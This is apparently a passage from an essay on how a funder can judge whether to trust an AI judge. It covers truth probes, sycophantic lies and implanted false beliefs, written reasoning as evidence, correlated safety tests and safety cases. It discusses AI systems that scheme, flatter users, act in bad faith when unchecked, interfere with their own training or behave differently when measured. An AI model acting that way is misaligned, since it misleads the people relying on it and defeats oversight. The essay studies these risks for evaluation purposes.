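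Training a probe this way takes labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They paired every question with the answers "Yes" and "No" and looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p₊ and p₋, made this sum as small as possible:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second favours confident answers. Without it, a probe could get a perfect score of zero by giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Across ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Prompts full of wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's.

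A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this formula perfectly. For example, a probe gets a perfect score of zero if it gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for famous findings, and the reverse for obscure ones. The property the method finds depends on what stands out in the activations. When the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, the probes did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad, and many had learned to sort by the added word. When a character called Alice gave an opinion of each film, the probes learned Alice's opinion.

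All of these models are now old, but the problem isn't limited to them or to probes trained without labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a distinction that Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. The difference matters only where people are wrong. Both give the same answers to questions that people answer correctly, so labels from those questions can't show which one a probe has found.

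### Whether probes work on new topics

The funder would have to train a probe on labelled claims and use it on unlabelled ones, so it has to work outside its training topic. Researchers commonly score probes by the probability that a random true claim gets a higher reading than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Some probes work well on material unlike their training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether published probes from 2023 only pick up wording. A classifier that saw only the wording of statements about cities was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish translations, while the probes, trained on the same city statements, were right 96% and 99% of the time in two models. Canavan and colleagues found that their probes often followed political leaning instead of accuracy, but they also had one clear success. In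 a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 at telling harmless computer commands from malicious ones, though it scored 0.67 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

But probes can fail to transfer to the lies a funder would want to catch. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. The researchers then asked a model science questions twice, the second time with a note from a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. The probes scored only about 0.55 on these lies. Some switches may have been real changes of mind, since an expert's opinion is evidence, but a funder could hardly rely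 on a probe that misses most of them.

A probe trained on every kind of example together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. The model's activations therefore contained a general signal that the narrower probes had missed. This counts against *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which concluded from similar failures that models represent truth in separate and irreconcilable ways for different tasks. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found that varied training data helps. Probes trained only on common misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other sets of questions, and training on several sets raised the scores for three newer models by 23 to 42 points out of 100. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss a new kind of deception.

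Another obstacle is that a probe trained on easy questions may fail on harder ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." It scored 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. The researchers used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. Even so, judging whether a finding will replicate is much harder than counting the French cities in a list, so a probe trained on such simple statements may not work for that judgment.

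A probe can also be less useful than a simpler method. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse in all 20 comparisons than a rule based only on length. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes mixed results from studies comparing probes with monitors that read only a model's text.

Even a perfect probe detects only what the model represents as true, which may be false. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to false claims they had implanted and to the facts those claims replaced. The probes generally classified the implanted claims as true and the replaced facts as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. A "true" result for finding 17 might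 therefore show little more than that the claim is widely repeated.

The funder can measure what a probe adds to the evidence it already has. The second judge agreed with 196 of the first judge's confident verdicts, and 176 of those were right. Suppose a probe contradicts the first judge on 16 of the 196, and the first judge was right on 12 of those 16. Setting the 16 aside would raise accuracy from 90% to 91%. Such a small gain would not be surprising, because Gorbett and colleagues found that probes on different models share errors at least as much as the models' written answers do.

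### What written reasoning can show

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and the funder can use that text in two ways. It can treat the text as an argument and check each step. This works however the judge reached its verdict, because a correct calculation is correct even if the judge added it afterwards. The funder can also treat the text as evidence of how the judge works, but that depends on whether the text describes the computation that produced the verdict.

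A judge's written reasoning is most useful as evidence of how it reached its answer when it reveals a problem. If the judge writes that the funder would probably prefer a positive answer, the funder learns something it could not have learned from an accuracy figure. Reasoning that shows no problem is weaker evidence, because training can shape the reasoning to look good just as it shapes the final answer. A model can also do part of the work internally without writing it down.

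The funder can test whether the judge's written reasoning leaves out things that affected its verdicts. Suppose the funder asks the judge about 100 findings twice in the same words, and 4 verdicts differ by chance. It then asks again, adding that the board likes the finding, and 15 verdicts differ from the first round. The remark probably accounts for about 11 of those changes. If the written reasoning mentions the board in only 2 of the 15 cases, it usually leaves out the remark's influence.

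The funder can also test the judge's stated reasons. If the judge writes that it doubts finding 17 mainly because the study had only 40 participants, the funder can submit a copy with 4,000 participants and matching statistics. If the estimate hardly changes, the sample size was not the main reason.

Long and careful reasoning does not show that the judge would have corrected a mistake. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, including an instruction to think for a full working day. None consistently weakened the false claims, though the tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) because longer reasoning became repetitive. In one case, the model generated the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, compared it with the false claim of 450°F, and chose 450°F. Models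 rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early on.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it, as UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### What this evidence adds to a test record

Evidence about the judge mainly helps show whether it behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers, which a test record can't settle. The funder's judge was right on 85% of its confident verdicts in testing. Suppose the funder sees a 10% chance that the judge is less careful on findings it recognises as untested, and that its accuracy on them would then be only 60%. If those findings are otherwise like the tested ones, the judge's expected accuracy on them is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5%. If probes and written reasoning lower the 10% chance to 2%, the estimate rises to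 84.5%. Complete certainty about the judge's good faith would raise it only to 85%, because the judge would still make honest mistakes at the rate it did in testing.

The funder also needs cases with known answers to decide how far a clean result from a probe should lower its suspicion. Someone must have tested the probe on models known to be misleading people and on honest models, and counted how many of each it flagged. Without those counts, the drop in suspicion from 10% to 2% would be a guess.

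Facts about the judge's training suggest what to test. If the developer rewarded the judge for human approval, the funder should include questions where the true answer is unwelcome. If the training text contained many popular accounts of psychology, the funder should look separately at the judge's answers about famous findings that failed to replicate.

Good faith matters more when one wrong answer can do great harm. Asked whether other AI systems are safe to release, a judge acting in bad faith might be right about 99 harmless systems and wrong about the one dangerous one. Its test record would look excellent, and the danger would not show in the average in the funder's calculation.

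## Combining the evidence and deciding how far to rely

The funder now has a test record, a second judge, reviewers' verdicts and some evidence about how its judge works. Whether this is enough depends on how the funder will use the judge's verdicts. An accuracy of 85% is ample for choosing which papers to read first, but it may be far too low for choosing which programmes to build.

### The probability a decision needs

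Suppose a programme built on a sound finding gains the funder $100,000 and one built on a false finding loses $900,000, both compared with leaving the finding alone. If the finding holds up with probability p, building on it pays on average when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss, or p > loss / (loss + gain).

The break-even probability here is 900/(900 + 100) = 90%. The judge's high-confidence verdicts were right 85% of the time in testing, so each programme would lose $50,000 on average (0.15 × $900,000 − 0.85 × $100,000). Using the judge's own average estimate of 93% would have given an expected gain of $30,000 instead.

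The table compares the funder's options. The rows for the second judge and the reviewers use their results on the 240 confident verdicts with known outcomes.

| Plan | Accepted findings that hold up | Break-even | Average result per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on every high-confidence finding | 85% | 90% | −$50,000 |
| Build only where a second judge agrees | 90% | 90% | −$2,000 |
| Build only where reviewers approve | 89% | 90% | −$7,000, before paying the reviewers |
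| Build a first stage that can lose at most $200,000 | 85% | 67% | +$55,000 |
| Repeat each finding first, for $50,000 | 100%, since the repeat is the ground truth | none | +$35,000 |

A stricter cut-off and human review both help, but neither quite reaches 90% accuracy. Accepting only verdicts given with 99% confidence looks better, since all 30 of those in the test were right, but 30 successes only just support a rate above 90%, and they support nothing if the judge had already read the results. Another 30 successes on findings the judge could not have read about would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 5%. Labelling more verdicts from the whole high-confidence group would probably just confirm that the group falls short of 90%.

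Limiting the loss changes whether to rely on the judge, even without new evidence about the judge. But this works only if staff keep to the limit. If they keep paying for a failing programme because they have already started it, the loss can grow back towards $900,000 and the break-even probability towards 90%.

It is worth spending up to $85,000 to repeat a high-confidence finding before building on it, because there is an 85% chance that it will hold up and lead to a $100,000 gain. For a middle-range finding, which has a 45% chance of holding up, the limit is $45,000. So a judge that isn't accurate enough to replace the repeats can still save money by choosing which ones to run.

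These averages do not show the risk that many programmes fail together. If the judge misreads one experimental method and 40 of 100 programmes depend on it, the funder could lose all 40. The funder should therefore limit how many programmes depend on any one method, even when each looks worthwhile alone.

### Why the evidence cannot simply be multiplied

The funder might hope that a verdict with both the second judge's agreement and the reviewers' approval would clear the threshold.

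The usual way to combine evidence is to multiply odds. Of the 240 verdicts, 204 were right and 36 wrong, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1. The second judge agreed with 176 of the right verdicts (86%) and 20 of the wrong ones (56%), so its agreement multiplies the odds by 1.55. The reviewers approved 184 of the right verdicts (90%) and 22 of the wrong ones (61%), so their approval multiplies the odds by 1.48. The combined odds are 13 to 1, or a 93% chance that the verdict is right, which is high enough to build.

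But this calculation assumes that the second judge and the reviewers err independently, both when they approve wrong verdicts and when they reject right ones. The reviewers could have approved all 20 of the wrong verdicts that the second judge accepted, or as few as 6. Depending on the overlaps, between 89% and 97% of the verdicts approved by both could be right. The funder has the labels, so it can count the overlaps.

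People who assess the safety of AI systems seldom have such counts. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the model then passes ten safety tests. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3.

1. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9/0.3 = 3.
2. If the tests are independent, ten passes multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the probability that the model is safe is over 99.99%.
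3. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets unsafe models pass as often as safe ones. For example, they might all rely on the model revealing its aims in its written reasoning.
4. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An unsafe model does so with probability 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7%, nearly all of it from the flaw.
5. The odds of safety are therefore only 5 to 1, or 83%.

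If releasing an unsafe model does 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, the probability that the model is safe must be at least 99.9% for release to break even. The probability from the first calculation is easily above that threshold, and the probability from the second is far below it.

More tests of the same kind would barely help, because the first three passes already bring the probability to 81% and even a thousand could not raise it above about 83%. A single pass on a test without the flaw would raise it to 94%. Reducing the chance of the flaw from 20% to 2% would raise the probability to 98%.

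Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a similar example from software. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and analyzing the code without running it gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts multiply to 5% × 10% = 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the methods are independent and adequate, their formula lowers the confidence to 89.5%.

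That is less than the confidence from testing alone, because the formula counts confidence as zero when independence fails. Using the 95% from testing in those cases instead would give a combined confidence of about 99%. The assumption about dependence matters much more when the evidence is weak. Two methods that each give 49% confidence could together give anything from 49%, if they rule out the same problems, to 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones.

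### False assurance without sabotage

Shared flaws matter especially for proposals to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether later AI systems are safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such research could give a confident and badly wrong answer even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

In one plan, people and one generation of agents together write an overall safety assessment of the next generation, in which they estimate the probability that the new agents are not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors.

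The assessment can fail at two levels. At the level of single outputs, a piece of research may be wrong because it depends on a judgment that people systematically get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave reveals about a much larger one.

An assessment may combine papers badly even if every paper is right within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is undermined.

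These links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, all the papers that had set this possibility aside would become unreliable at once. Basing the assessment on a few key papers makes the links easier to trace, but it requires trusting the agent that chose the papers.

Human research contains errors and shared assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research may be harder to find:

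- Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not. A model can sometimes recognise from subtle clues who wrote a text, so a test written by an agent might give itself away in a manner no reviewer would think to check.
- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, which makes their errors more alike than those of separate human researchers.
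- Agents produce far more research, which means more errors in total, less time to review each paper and more hidden links between papers.
- Some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

Errors could spread further once agents also design the measures of success. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that tried to improve the score.

Science usually recovers from shared errors because wrong ideas eventually fail. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Their mistake did no great harm in the meantime, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI system is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it. The safety assessment therefore has to be right the first time, and Bowkis and colleagues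 think neither main approach can yet ensure this. Training proxies need a separate check that success on them carries over to questions whose answers can't be checked, and existing oversight protocols don't handle correlated probabilities when they combine the answers to parts of a question.

The argument describes a way to fail but doesn't estimate how likely that failure is. Its examples of current misbehaviour are also errors that people caught. But the point about aggregation doesn't depend on AI research being worse than human research, because a 20% chance of a shared flaw has the same effect whoever wrote the tests.

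### Objections to the argument

One commenter thought the paper gave too much attention to overconfidence and too little to bad evidence. The commenter expected people to give AI research less weight because they know it contains mistakes. Millions of AI-written papers might then change minds only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity. Someone who replied agreed that deciding how much to trust such work is a core problem. They had tried building tools that list the assumptions and data sets that studies share, but had not yet found a version worth using.

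An assessor who gives AI research less weight needs to cap the combined weight of tests that could fail together, because discounting each test separately doesn't account for a shared flaw. In the example of the ten tests, halving the weight of every pass (multiplying the odds by √3 instead of 3) would still give odds of 243 to 1, or 99.6%, even though the shared flaw limits the odds to 5 to 1 however many tests there are.

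Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, thought part of the problem was easier than the paper suggests, because testers can list the situations that matter, measure how many they have covered, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in each. The commenter conceded that this does not solve the problem of correlated evidence, and that the hardest cases are those where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

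Better ways of combining evidence may not be enough. Before 2008, analysts who priced mortgage securities estimated correlations from a period when house prices had only risen, and combining those data better would not have revealed the danger. Some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as specified, and researchers from outside the engineering teams had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing. These examples support bringing in people who don't share the assessors' assumptions, although outsiders can miss things too.

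Someone else asked whether the criticism applies only to plans to assess one model after another, and not to having AI systems build a complete theory of alignment from the ground up. People would still need grounds for believing that theory, and it might well depend on arguments they couldn't follow.

### Belief networks in safety cases

Bowkis and colleagues mention a possible remedy from safety engineering, the Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram in which each box stands for a claim and arrows show which claims affect which others. For each claim, the assessor states how probable it is under every combination of truth and falsity of the claims that point to it. Software then calculates the overall probability of each claim.

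A network for the ten safety tests would have one box for "the model is safe" and another for "the tests share a flaw", with arrows from both to each test. It would give 83% instead of 99.99%. It can also show which evidence to gather next. Suppose the assessor runs one of the tests on a different model that is known to be unsafe:

| Result for the unsafe model | Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that the original model is safe |
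|---|---|---|
| Before this check | 20% | 83% |
| The test catches it | 3% | 97% |
| It passes | 43% | 70% |

This one check is more informative than any number of further passes by the original model. The check assumes that the flaw would hide faults in both the known model and the model under assessment. The network includes the flaw only because somebody thought of it, and the 20% is still a judgment.

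*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components that must all hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

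Under this method, each added uncertain step lowers the result, so a thorough case can look worse than a careless one. The components are also not fully independent, because the same staff and budget may support both detecting an attack and shutting the system down.

Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed that multiplication in earlier work and no longer recommend it for general use. They now match the arithmetic to the way the evidence fits together:

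- When different methods support the same claim, multiply the doubts if the methods are independent. If they largely overlap, use the higher of the two confidences.
- When each piece of evidence covers a different part of the risk, take a weighted average. If three parts carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the overall confidence is 90.5%.
- When every step is necessary, multiply the confidences if the steps are independent. If they may not be, add up the doubts, which gives a safe lower limit on confidence.

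There is little evidence that any such method produces trustworthy numbers. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for NASA, five of them based on belief networks. They found cases in which nine of the methods, including three based on belief networks, gave implausible results. For two of the remaining three methods, they had no worked example to build on.

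One common fault was that a method could hide missing evidence. For example, if confidence is 95% for each of twenty hazards and zero for a twenty-first, the average is still about 90%, even though nobody has dealt with the last hazard.

The empirical support consisted of one experiment with 31 students and one survey of 21 safety experts, and neither concerned a belief network. In the experiment, a method's results differed from the students' judgments by about as much as a student's two judgments of the same argument differed from each other. But the researchers used the same data to set up the method and to test it. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their newer method avoids the known counterexamples, but this doesn't establish that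 its probabilities are accurate.

The methods also take work. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that applying a belief network to a safety case with about 350 parts takes 480 decisions on average and 971 at worst. They put the average time at 14 hours, assuming five minutes for each piece of evidence, half a minute for each other decision, and software that fills in standard settings for four fifths of the reasoning steps. Because they model the argument as a simple tree, the estimate leaves out the search for assumptions shared by distant branches, which may be the hardest part.

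The funder can therefore use a small network to find shared assumptions and see how much they matter, without treating the final figure as a measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby use two historical cases to argue for using numbers with care. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

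Barrett and colleagues add the rule that, regardless of the numbers, an open objection leaves the main claim unsupported until somebody refutes it, changes the system or the argument to deal with it, or explicitly accepts the remaining risk. They recommend that people outside the developer look for such objections. They also suggest using language models as a panel of experts to estimate probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. However, models that share errors could reproduce the same wrong estimate.

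### When a test expires

Even a sound case for relying on a judge weakens over time. Wang calculates how long a test stays valid by dividing the tolerable error by the rate at which the error grows. With a tolerance of 5 points and a drift of 1 point a month, a test stays valid for five months. In Wang's examples, the period ranges from months for medical AI to hours for financial trading.

Wang's formula concerns calibration error, but the same arithmetic works for accuracy. If the funder builds only first stages, it needs the judge to be right 67% of the time. The lower end of its test interval is 78%, which leaves a margin of 11 points, enough for eleven months at the same rate of drift. If the funder wants to build full programmes, the break-even is 90%, so it has no margin and the test result is too low to justify relying on the judge at any point.

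Accuracy can drift even if the judge doesn't change. New studies may use methods the judge has rarely seen, and researchers who learn that the funder uses an AI judge may start tailoring their papers to it. If the model version, instructions or search tools change, the funder should immediately treat the test as expired.

Small tests are poor at detecting drift. If the funder tests the judge twice with 120 labels each time, the difference between the two results has a margin of error of about 9 points. A drift of 1 point a month would take nine months to exceed that, past the five-month limit in Wang's formula. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require nearly 400 labels in each test. The funder should therefore set the expiry date from a pessimistic guess about drift instead of waiting for a visible decline.

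The programmes will provide new labels, and the funder can decide in advance which results would make it stop relying on the judge. For example, the funder might suspend the judge if 7 or more of the next 20 findings it builds on fail. A judge that is still 85% accurate would trigger this rule only about 2% of the time, while one that had fallen to 67% would trigger it about half the time. These results cover only findings the judge favoured, so the funder should also repeat a few that the judge rejected.

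### What a written case for reliance must contain

The funder should write down its case before it acts, so that someone who disagrees can find the assumption to challenge. The right-hand column lists reasons to stop using the judge until somebody has dealt with the problem. A developer deciding whether to release an AI system needs the same entries, but withdrawing the system later may not undo the harm, so the developer should rely less on that option and needs stronger evidence before release.

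| What the case must state | The funder's entry | When to withdraw reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, the possible gain and loss, and the break-even probability | First stages only, each losing at most $200,000; 67% | Staff want to use the verdicts for larger commitments |
| What counts as a right answer | A repeat finds a significant effect in the same direction | The decision turns out to depend on something else, such as the size of the effect |
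| The exact system | Model version, instructions, search tools and number of runs | Any of these changes |
| The test results | 102 of 120 high-confidence findings held up (78% to 90%), with the checks for leaked answers and the score of a simple forecast | Leaked answers explain the result, or the simple forecast does as well |
| Why the results should carry over | The mix of fields, and the largest hidden difference the plan could survive | The funder asks about a kind of finding that the test did not cover |
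| Assumptions that several pieces of evidence share | Both judges may have learned from the same commentary, so their agreement counts for only as much as the labels support | A shared assumption fails, which removes all the evidence that depends on it |
| Open objections, and who looked for them | The outside challengers' names, their objections and the funder's answers | An unanswered objection could bring the estimate below break-even |
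| A limit on losses from one cause | At most 20 programmes that depend on the same method | Several programmes fail for the same reason |
| An expiry date, a stopping rule and a person with the power to stop | Eleven months; 7 failures in 20; a named member of the board | The date passes, the rule is triggered, or nobody holds that power |
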